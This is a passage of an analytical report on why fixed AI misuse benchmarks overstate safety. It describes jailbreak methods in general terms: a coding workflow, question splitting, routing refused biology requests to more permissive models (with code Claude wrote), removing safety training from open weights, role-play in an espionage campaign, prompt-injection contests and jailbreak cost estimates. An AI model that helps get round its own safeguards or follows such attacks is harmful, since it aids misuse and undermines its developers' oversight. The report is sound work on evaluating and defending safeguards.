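This is a cleaner comparison than Cisco's because the requests, models and settings stayed the same. Kumar and Maple also tried two simpler changes, putting the request in a data file and asking for a single code edit. Each again produced 8 successes in 816 attempts, so the longer workflow seems to have caused the difference.

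None of those eight direct successes came from HarmBench or AdvBench, which together supplied 126 of the requests. Across the four models, that made 504 failed direct attempts, from which a tester could properly conclude that the success rate for direct requests like these was below about 0.6%. When the same requests were made to the same models through the coding workflow, the success rate was 100%.

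The perfect score still calls for some caution. The experiment covered one coding tool between April and June 2026, and hosted models change. Kumar and Maple had judged all 816 answers harmful before two experts labelled them, and the experts' agreement would be more convincing if the set had included some harmless answers. The scoring rules required specific, usable content, but the study doesn't report whether the instructions would work. Some AdvBench answers are also easy to find on Google, as the small search test found for HarmBench. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that refusals failed, but much weaker evidence of how much an attacker would gain.

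### From a guarded model to a less guarded one

Someone whose request is refused can ask another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a platform that automatically sent refused requests to another model. The platform gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

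In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found that the platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model any request that Claude was likely to refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they ran a test that failed if prompts Claude normally rejects still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

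This case shows that a safeguard can work without stopping the activity it was meant to stop. The filter blocked every exchange connected with the original request, so a benchmark containing that request would have recorded a success. But the research continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Anthropic says it doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and similar work can lead to vaccines.

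In another case, the switch did put the user at a disadvantage. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. The company has an interest in concluding that its filters worked, but it had seen the exchanges and could compare them with what each model can do.

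How much good a refusal does depends on the attacker's next-best option. Suppose a guarded model could answer 80% of an attacker's technical questions correctly but refuses. If a permissive rival answers 75% correctly, the refusal only slightly reduces the help the attacker gets. If the best alternative answers only 30% correctly, the refusal reduces that help a lot. A benchmark run on the guarded model gives the same score in both cases. Criminologists face the same problem when police block a crime in one place and it moves elsewhere, which they call displacement.

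### From prompting to altering the model

When people use a company's model over the internet, the company can monitor them, ban them or add a filter. It can't do this to someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. That person can train the model further until it stops refusing. Brown and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Gade and colleagues cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

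A refusal score for an open-weight model therefore describes the version its developer released. Beam's 64.6% refusal rate on high-risk biology requests helps predict how it would respond to people who use it unmodified, but is little help in predicting what it would do for someone willing to retrain it. A knowledge test would be a better guide to that.

Attackers can also use an altered model against a guarded one. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to split questions more effectively for the strongest version of their splitting attack, using 700 examples based on harmless exam questions. With this training and a larger number of parts, the attacker's score rose from 52.0% to 68.8% against o3 and from 45.3% to 50.6% against GPT-5. Further tests suggested that the training had improved Qwen's ability to split questions rather than its general knowledge. Because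 the training examples were harmless, screening them for dangerous content would have removed nothing.

Many attackers may not need to change anything. On HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, most of the models Brown and colleagues tested, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% with just a simple jailbreak template. But the weak models lacked ability, and Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as guessing on the 50 harder biology questions. The protection that comes from this lack of ability shrinks as open-weight models improve, even if nobody finds a new attack.

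It is hard to know how often people alter models for misuse. AI companies publish the most detailed reports on misuse, but they mainly see what happens on their own services.

### What recorded misuse looked like

Companies' threat reports are the best evidence of which routes attackers actually take, since experiments show only which routes they could take. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, the operators chose targets that included technology firms and government agencies, and used role-play to convince Claude that it was helping legitimate security testers. Claude then did most of the work, while people did about 10–20%, mainly approving major decisions. Brown and colleagues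 cite the campaign as an example of misuse spread over separate requests that look harmless.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that the same way of working had spread to every type of attacker it had investigated, from state agencies to individuals. The table compares methods from the recorded cases with what fixed benchmarks usually contain.

| Method | Recorded case | Do fixed benchmarks contain it? |
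|---|---|---|
| Posing as a legitimate professional | GTG-1002 | Partly, in shared jailbreak templates |
| Softening a request after an objection | Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | Partly, when a program rewords requests |
| Making many mundane requests | Buying restricted equipment for Russian customers | Rarely |
| Sending refused requests to another company's model | Biology research platform | No, because each run tests one model |
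| Using stolen or resold access | Hacktivist and extortion groups | No, because the tests don't cover accounts |

The influence operation shows that responding to an objection can take little effort. The operator used Claude to score journalists at a radio station partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring. The operator also attributed claims to anonymous sources after Claude refused to name real people as militants.

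The equipment buyer would be harder to represent in a benchmark. They asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane by itself. The misuse showed when the requests were combined with other material, such as briefings about how to get around European trade controls. Brown and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2025 threat report, in which people using false identities to apply for remote jobs had language models write cover letters and interview answers. A model that refused to write cover letters would be useless to honest applicants, so a test can't simply mark those requests as harmful.

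In two cases, attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a company's model, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on other people's keys. A member of an extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Resellers can also hide who is using a model. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so anyone monitoring it would have seen a mixture of their requests.

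Anthropic says that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, and that the methods included stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. A benchmark could include requests about all of these methods and still leave out how the attackers got help from AI, which often involved several agents working for hours and saving their progress between sessions.

These cases can't be used to estimate how common each method is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Threat reports also leave out attackers whom nobody detected and people who gave up after one refusal. If many people gave up this way, ordinary refusals prevent much more misuse than a list of determined attackers would suggest.

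### What switching costs the attacker

Getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a good answer. The 2024 StrongREJECT paper argues that many jailbreaks look more effective than they are, because the methods that make a model comply also tend to make its answers worse. Researchers have since called this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. A benchmark that counts every compliant answer as a successful attack would not measure this loss.

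Brown and colleagues found that on ordinary WMDP questions, which the guarded model was willing to answer, splitting a question into parts gave worse results than asking it directly. The parts may leave out something important, or the weak model may combine the answers badly. Splitting therefore makes sense only when the guarded model refuses the direct question, and even then the attacker gets less than that model could have provided.

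Their jailbreak results show less sign of lost accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77.7% of the harmful biology questions right when asked directly, and between 84.0% and 86.1% with the four jailbreaks. However, a jailbreak could raise the score by reducing refusals even if it made the model's answers less accurate. Choosing one of several options is also easier than writing a long set of instructions, where a single error can ruin the result.

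The tax may also differ between methods. All the answers in Kumar and Maple's coding workflow met a standard that excluded vague and partial replies, so that method doesn't seem to have made the answers much less specific, but whether it made them less accurate is unknown.

Longer attacks have another drawback for attackers because they leave more evidence. Brown and colleagues tested how well a monitor could detect splitting. They measured AUC, the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After extra training on examples of each attack, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

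The monitor did better when it evaluated users instead of single prompts. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to evaluate them together, which raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker can respond by sending many harmless questions as filler. Filler would displace the suspicious prompts if the monitor kept only the latest ones, so keeping the most suspicious ones helps, but enough filler still caused many more false alarms.

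False alarms matter because attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor flags 80% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 80 attackers and about 10,000 other people. A company could use those flags to decide whom to investigate, but it couldn't reasonably ban everyone flagged.

The method also assumes that a company can connect all of a person's requests. Attackers can prevent this by using stolen keys, new accounts or resellers. These routes take money or effort and add risks, since the owner of a stolen key may notice the activity and cancel the key.

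Detection has still worked in some real cases. Anthropic found the whole biology platform through a single blocked grant application, and might have missed it if the developers had sent every sensitive request elsewhere from the start. Anthropic also caught several influence operations before they built an audience. One had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little visible response from real readers.

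Limits on access have also held against at least one persistent attacker. A Russian-speaking criminal group wanted to use a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model. It stole working API keys from one AI vendor, but according to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed.

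## Do red-teaming and regularly renewed tests solve the problem?

Red-teaming and regularly renewed tests reveal failures that an old list of prompts would miss, but they can't rule out a better attack. In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures in a particular system as an attacker would, changing their methods and trying again after a refusal. Developers can also renew a benchmark every few months so that it contains recent attacks. Even if a system passes, the result depends on who searched for failures, how long they had and which methods they tried.

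### Measuring effort instead of a pass rate

A fixed benchmark produces a pass rate, while a search can also measure how much work it took to break the system, in attempts, hours or dollars. That measure is closer to what a developer needs to know about the fraudster with one account and a week to spare. It also distinguishes a system that takes ten minutes to break from one that takes a month, whereas a pass mark would fail both.

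The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how long its red-teamers take to find universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests that began in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at about 40-fold.

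That is a large improvement, but 40 times ten minutes is still less than seven hours, or about one working day for a specialist. An amateur would probably need longer, unless a specialist had already published the method. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies.

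The time it takes to find a break also depends on how much access the testers have. In 2025, Anthropic published the results of thousands of hours of red-teaming against its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out. It also gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifier system, and CyberScoop reports that they found a new universal jailbreak. Another developer gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and models without guardrails. Ordinary attackers don't get this access, so a break that takes government testers a day may take a customer much longer. But the Anthropic case suggests that even thousands of hours of searching can miss a weakness that someone else finds.

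### A public contest on 13 models

Contests bring in many more people to search for attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran one on prompt injection with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that leading models increasingly resist known attacks, so evaluators need people to invent new ones for a particular target.

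*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents for $40,000 in prizes. Participants could see the conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause. An attack normally counted only if the agent took that action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

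These rates count every attempt, including quick experiments that the participant never submitted for judging. More selective participants would have produced higher rates against the same models. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

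Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that there was no sign of a plateau and that more effort always produced more breaks. But participants may not have kept finding new weaknesses at the same pace, because someone with a working template can reuse it with small changes, and each version counts as another success. One person produced a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios the team designed and on nine models.

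Successful attacks on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sped up somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody had found an effective strategy and others reused it. A test that stopped at 4,000 attempts would have made those models look safer than they were.

Afterwards, the team replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first result is based on just 44 attacks, but the same pattern appeared across the other models.

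An attacker who breaks the strongest model can therefore expect the same text to break many weaker ones. A collection of attacks on weak models, even a large, new one, provides little evidence about strong models.

The replay also shows that model rankings can change when a contest becomes a stored test and people can no longer tailor attacks to each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in the contest, but in the replay, attacks succeeded on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Attacks succeeded only 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part in the contest. That may reflect a real improvement, but nobody had yet tried to design an attack for the newer model.

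Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. They also asked companies to switch off their external filters, which also made attacks easier. But the rates aren't an upper bound for more skilled attackers, and a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The contest also excluded multi-turn attacks.

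### The price of a universal jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The team broke more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into components and built a tool to recombine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. To measure effort, the team then estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same tool would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

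| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

If $58 is enough to find a reusable jailbreak, the safeguards offer little protection against anyone with a modest budget and some technical ability. FAR.AI says a person could find some of the components in about 15 minutes on public forums and in code repositories. Grok's cyber safeguards cost even less to break, at $24.

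The prices leave out some costs and savings. An attacker without FAR.AI's tool would have to build something similar or search by hand, while an attacker who finds someone else's working jailbreak pays nothing. The test also doesn't measure how useful the answers are, so a model that gives bad advice after a $58 jailbreak may add less risk than one that gives excellent advice after a $10,000 jailbreak.

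The table also shows how much the result depends on the attacker's skill. If each attack counts at most once, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. FAR.AI calls its headline prices optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort.

### What "none found" means

It would be easy to read the last two rows of the table as saying that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least $14,200. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Suppose each attack in a search costs *c* dollars to try and has the same independent chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak. An attacker will then spend *c*/*p* on average before finding one. If *n* attacks have all failed, the 3/*n* rule puts *p* below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the average cost is at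 least

*c* ÷ (3/*n*) = *nc*/3.

A search that costs $14,200 and finds nothing is compatible with an average price of about $4,700, a third of that cost. This is still about 80 times the price for Grok 4.5, so the comparison between models holds. The exact figure matters more to a developer that wants to say its system is beyond a particular attacker's budget.

Some attackers will also succeed after spending much less than the average. Even if the average cost of finding a jailbreak were $14,200, someone who spent $1,000 would have about a 7% chance of finding one. Among 100 people who each spent that much, about seven would succeed, and any of them could share the jailbreak with the rest.

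All of this applies only to attacks that FAR.AI's tool could generate. The first version of its standard leaves out more complex and expensive attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 described earlier found that both models were most vulnerable to an attack of this kind, the rewording program TAP. The two results are compatible, because an attack can succeed on some requests without being a universal jailbreak. But a buyer who knew only the leaderboard result might expect Fable 5 to resist TAP too.

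The definition of a universal jailbreak matters for the same reason. A method that works on half the requests in a domain wouldn't count as one, but it could be enough for an attacker with a single question. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, tested for individual successes. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), which relies on GAO's summary of its report, says that covert testers got a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid from each of the four platforms in under 12 hours. The platforms may have been running older models than the ones FAR.AI tested. Even so, a service can give a dangerous answer when no one has found a universal jailbreak.

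FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says it withheld some attacks. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards covers attacks that other developers already defend against in working products, so a model that fails it lacks protection known to be feasible. Passing shows only that the model resists those attacks.

### Renewing the benchmark

Having skilled people search for attacks on every new model is expensive. Some teams instead compile a list of attacks from such searches, run the same list on many models, and replace it when it gets old.

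Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran existing attack programs against four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of disguised requests. They then tried the disguised requests on all four models and, in the most effective version, kept the 500 that worked on the most models as a benchmark they could run unchanged on other systems.

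The benchmark had an average attack success rate of 81.8% on ten models that weren't used to build it. HarmBench's own requests had a rate of 18.4%, and 500 prompts drawn at random from the pool had a rate of 53.1%, so the selection step made a large difference. But a benchmark whose attacks succeed on nearly every model is poor at ranking them. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The selection with the highest success rate separated 71% of pairs, and the random selection separated 87%. Another method, which chose the best prompts for each request in turn, separated 84% and still had a success rate of 73.3%.

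A new version of the benchmark that reused none of the original prompts ranked ten models in nearly the same order as the old version, disagreeing on only 4 of the 45 possible pairs. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that developers will train on the published prompts, since the test can be replaced without much change in the ranking.

But this kind of renewal mostly changes the prompts' wording. The new prompts come from the same attack programs until somebody adds others, so a model that has learned to resist those programs may do well on every edition. In one comparison, attacks on a version of Llama 3 trained with the Circuit Breakers defence succeeded only 7% of the time. Nasr and colleagues later trained an attack against Circuit Breakers that succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench's requests. The two teams may have used different underlying models, but the gap is much too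 wide to treat the 7% as an estimate of what a determined attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't replace red-teaming.

Contests can bring in methods that no existing program contains. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold their contest every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan already uses attacks from its public contests in the tests it publishes on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data.

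Two of the benchmarks measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, using both single messages and conversations. Their headline result is the chance that one attempt succeeds. That chance was 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures understate the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. iAfrica, relying on TechCrunch's coverage, says the tracker also showed that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

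The tracker allows 15 attacks in its prompt injection test, and iAfrica reports attack success rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, attackers with up to 320 queries succeeded against Argon in about a third of scenarios. The two results aren't directly comparable because the scenarios were different. But a reader who saw only the tracker might conclude that prompt injections almost never work on Argon.

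### Who does the searching

The quality of a test with human attackers is limited by the attackers who take part. The contest's $40,000 works out at about $86 per participant, although it wasn't split equally. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who began partly because he found it funny to watch models fail. In almost a year, he entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges and earned $10,000, which is less than $10 per challenge.

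Criminals and state agencies may have much stronger incentives than contestants. An extortion group could make more from one successful attack than the entire prize fund, and someone who found a valuable jailbreak might prefer to keep it or sell it. But unlike criminals, contestants can fail thousands of times without losing an account or attracting the police, and feedback on the contest website helps them improve. Contest results could therefore overestimate the success of ordinary criminals and underestimate that of a well-funded group.

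A different problem for testers hired by a developer is that they often have too little time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. If testers find breaks at a steady rate, a three-day search that finds none supports a lower bound on the effort needed to break the model that is only a seventh of what a three-week search would support. The loss could be greater in practice, because testers must first learn how a system behaves before they can design attacks for it.

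Evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest. According to Forbes BiH, for example, Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models it ranks, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private testing to the same developers. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

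These connections are a good reason for other teams to repeat the tests, though they don't show that any score is wrong. Private test items make that harder because outsiders can't check whether the items are realistic or whether the judge scored them correctly. Researchers found both kinds of fault in public benchmarks only because they could read the prompts. One compromise is to let a body without a commercial stake see everything. After the contest, Gray Swan gave the full dataset to UK AISI and CAISI, and gave each developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones.

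### When the system changes after the test

A search result applies to one version of a system with particular filters and settings. Developers often change the system soon afterwards, sometimes because of the test. FAR.AI shared its findings with all the companies before publishing them, partly to help the companies improve their safeguards. The $58 price for Grok 4.5 may therefore have gone out of date quickly. A later change could also weaken a strong system.

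Small changes to a model can affect how often the same attacks succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their stored attacks on two versions of Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the version that reasons before it answers and 35% on the one that doesn't. The contest tested models without their usual filters, so its success rates don't apply to the products customers buy.

Red-teaming also has to be repeated after each repair. Suppose red-teamers find 40 jailbreaks, and the developer trains the model to refuse all of them. If the developer reruns the 40 and none works, it has learned that the repair worked on those prompts, but not how hard it would be to find a 41st, because the 40 have become a fixed benchmark. Measuring that requires a new search, preferably with some new people who aren't attached to the methods that used to work.

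The attack data that developers receive from contests can have the same effect. A developer may train its next model on that data, and the model will then do better against similar attacks in the next contest. The improvement is real for those attacks, but it may overstate how well the model would resist unfamiliar ones. Gray Swan holds back part of its data from developers to reduce this problem.

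### Why keep a fixed test as well

Searches are hard to compare over time. If attackers succeed in 2% of attempts in one quarterly contest and 1% in the next, the models could have become twice as hard to break, the new scenarios could be harder, or the best participants could have skipped the second contest. Zhang and colleagues point out that automated searches are also hard to compare, because each model faces different prompts and small changes in the set-up can greatly alter the success rate.

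The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* similarly distinguishes benchmarks, which it describes as replicable tests that allow comparisons over time and between models, from red-teaming, which it describes as a structured effort to find flaws. Developers need benchmarks as well as red-teaming, because only a repeatable test can show clearly whether their latest change broke something.

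Fixed tests can also show when a new defence is weaker against old attacks, which a search for new attacks might miss. RTV, the replacement for the defence JBShield, held up well against attacks designed for it but did worse than JBShield against some older ones. Old attacks still matter because people keep copying them.

The two tests are most useful when a developer runs both on the same version of its system. Suppose the success rate of the stored attacks stays at 1% from one release to the next, while the cost of finding a new jailbreak falls from $10,000 to $500. The safeguards probably haven't deteriorated against familiar methods, but either attackers have found better ones or the latest release has a new weakness. The developer can find out which by running the new search on the previous release. If the old release also breaks for $500, the attackers have improved, but if it still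 costs $10,000 to break, the developer should look at what it changed.

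## When have other fields declared success on a proxy measure and been wrong?

Two well-known laws describe how proxy measures go wrong. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. For example, if a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers have a reason to stop teaching whatever isn't on the exam.

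A measure can fail in two different ways, though people often quote the two laws as if they described a single problem. In gaming, the party under test makes the number look better than the facts justify. In displacement, the number may be accurate, but an outside opponent has moved to something it doesn't count. Suppose a city counts thefts from parked cars. If the police record some of the thefts as lost property, they are gaming the count, and an audit of their files could reveal it. If thieves switch to burgling houses, an audit would find nothing wrong with the count.

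Displacement can also cancel only part of a success. Let *M* be the harm that a defence prevents on the route it blocks, and *d* the harm that comes back by other routes, as a fraction of *M*. The net benefit is then

(1 − *d*) × *M*.

If *d* is 0.3, the defence keeps 70% of its apparent benefit. If the new route is more harmful than the old one, *d* can exceed 1, in which case the defence increases total harm. Measuring only the blocked route gives *M* but not *d*.

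### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as meeting legal pollution limits, and they met those limits in the laboratory. The official test measured exhaust while a car followed a set driving routine. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test.

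The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation in 2014, studied what the cars emitted in use rather than in official tests. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their analysis raised the questions that led regulators to the software. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says the notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so the software had gone undiscovered through several years of official tests.

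A week later, Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congressional Research Service, reported that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles. Their uncontrolled emissions of nitrogen oxides were 10 to 40 times the limit.

Developers can game a fixed misuse benchmark in a similar way. A developer who knows the test requests can train a model to refuse them without changing its other behaviour. The same can happen by accident if the test requests end up in the training data. Keeping test items private helps prevent both.

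The comparison with car emissions no longer holds once the gaming has been exposed. When researchers measured the cars in normal use, they got something close to the outcome that mattered, because nitrogen oxides don't adapt to exhaust controls. An AI company that replaces published prompts with secret ones, or with a sample of real conversations, gets a more accurate score, but attackers can still change their methods the following week.

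### Security grades in South Vietnam

The US command in South Vietnam used a measure that could be gamed and faced an opponent who could move elsewhere. In 1967 it introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American advisers graded the hamlets in their districts every month from A (best) to E, with a separate grade of V for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Headquarters added up the population in each grade, and officials treated a growing share of people in the better-graded hamlets as one sign of progress in the war.

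At the end of January 1968, communist forces launched the Tet offensive, attacking Saigon and most of the provincial capitals. The system graded rural hamlets, so even accurate grades would have contained little information about an assault on the cities. The grades then fell in many places as government troops left the countryside to defend the towns.

Tet didn't prove that the earlier grades were false, since the attackers failed to hold the cities and suffered very heavy losses. The larger problem is that a hamlet could be quiet because the government controlled it firmly or because the Viet Cong had no reason to fight there that month. A company that detects few jailbreaks on its service has the same problem, since its safeguards may be working or attackers may be using methods it doesn't recognise. The advisers were also grading places they had been sent to improve, much as developers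 often test their own models.

Benchmarks have one clear advantage over the hamlet grades because testers attack the system. The advisers mostly had to infer how a hamlet would withstand an attack from what they could see when it wasn't under attack or what local officials told them.

### Metal detectors at airports

US airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, found that between 1973 and 1976 hijackings fell substantially and the authorities caught every offender.

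The detectors probably don't explain the whole decline in hijackings. Courts had also become much harsher, with sentences averaging almost 30 years for hijackers convicted between 1972 and 1974. Hijacking had become more dangerous for offenders too, as none had died attempting it before the third quarter of 1971, but 7 of 68 were killed from then on. A later study, *Testing a rational choice model*, tried to separate these influences using hijackings from before 1986. It found that new attempts were less likely when metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made capture more certain. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" because it reduces hijackings.

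All these findings are about hijackings. Enders and Sandler suspected that a group that could no longer hijack planes would do something else. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* quotes Enders as saying that when one type of attack becomes more costly, rational terrorists substitute similar types.

To test this, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed attacks by transnational terrorists in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that follows several quantities at once and lets each depend on the recent past of all the others. With only one previous quarter included, a model of this kind looks like

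*y*ₜ = *a* + *B* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *c* *z*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

Here *y*ₜ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter *t*, *a* is a list of constants, and *B* describes how attacks in one quarter affect those in the next. The term *z*ₜ is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards, *c* lists the policy's effect on each type of attack, and *e*ₜ is the part of *y*ₜ that the other terms don't account for.

*c* is a list, so it can include both a policy's negative effect on hijackings and its positive effect on kidnappings. A researcher who modelled only hijackings would miss the effect on kidnappings.

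Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. Similarly, after the US fortified its embassies, barricade missions fell in the long run but assassinations rose.

The detectors still appear to have done some good. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies introduced between 1973 and 1986, including tougher laws and an air strike on Libya, and judged metal detectors the most successful. An increase in kidnappings shows that *d* is above zero, but whether it is above 1 depends on how many extra attacks there were and how much harm each did.

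A US National Science Foundation account of Sandler's research reports his conclusion that attackers who bypassed protected buildings and targeted people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. The incident count would then improve while the harm grew, just as an attack success rate can fall while the few remaining successes become more dangerous.

Displacement remains uncertain partly because there is little good research. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that displacement to other attacks "may" occur.

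Airport screening resembles a safeguard that blocks one kind of jailbreak, but attackers probably have an easier time switching between jailbreaks. Kidnapping is a poor substitute for hijacking if the aim is to divert a plane, but a fraudster whose request fails can get the same scam letter from a different prompt or model. Jailbreakers also risk much less if they fail. About one in ten of the later hijackers Landes studied died in the attempt, while someone who fails to jailbreak a chatbot usually loses a few minutes.

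### Chip cards and online fraud

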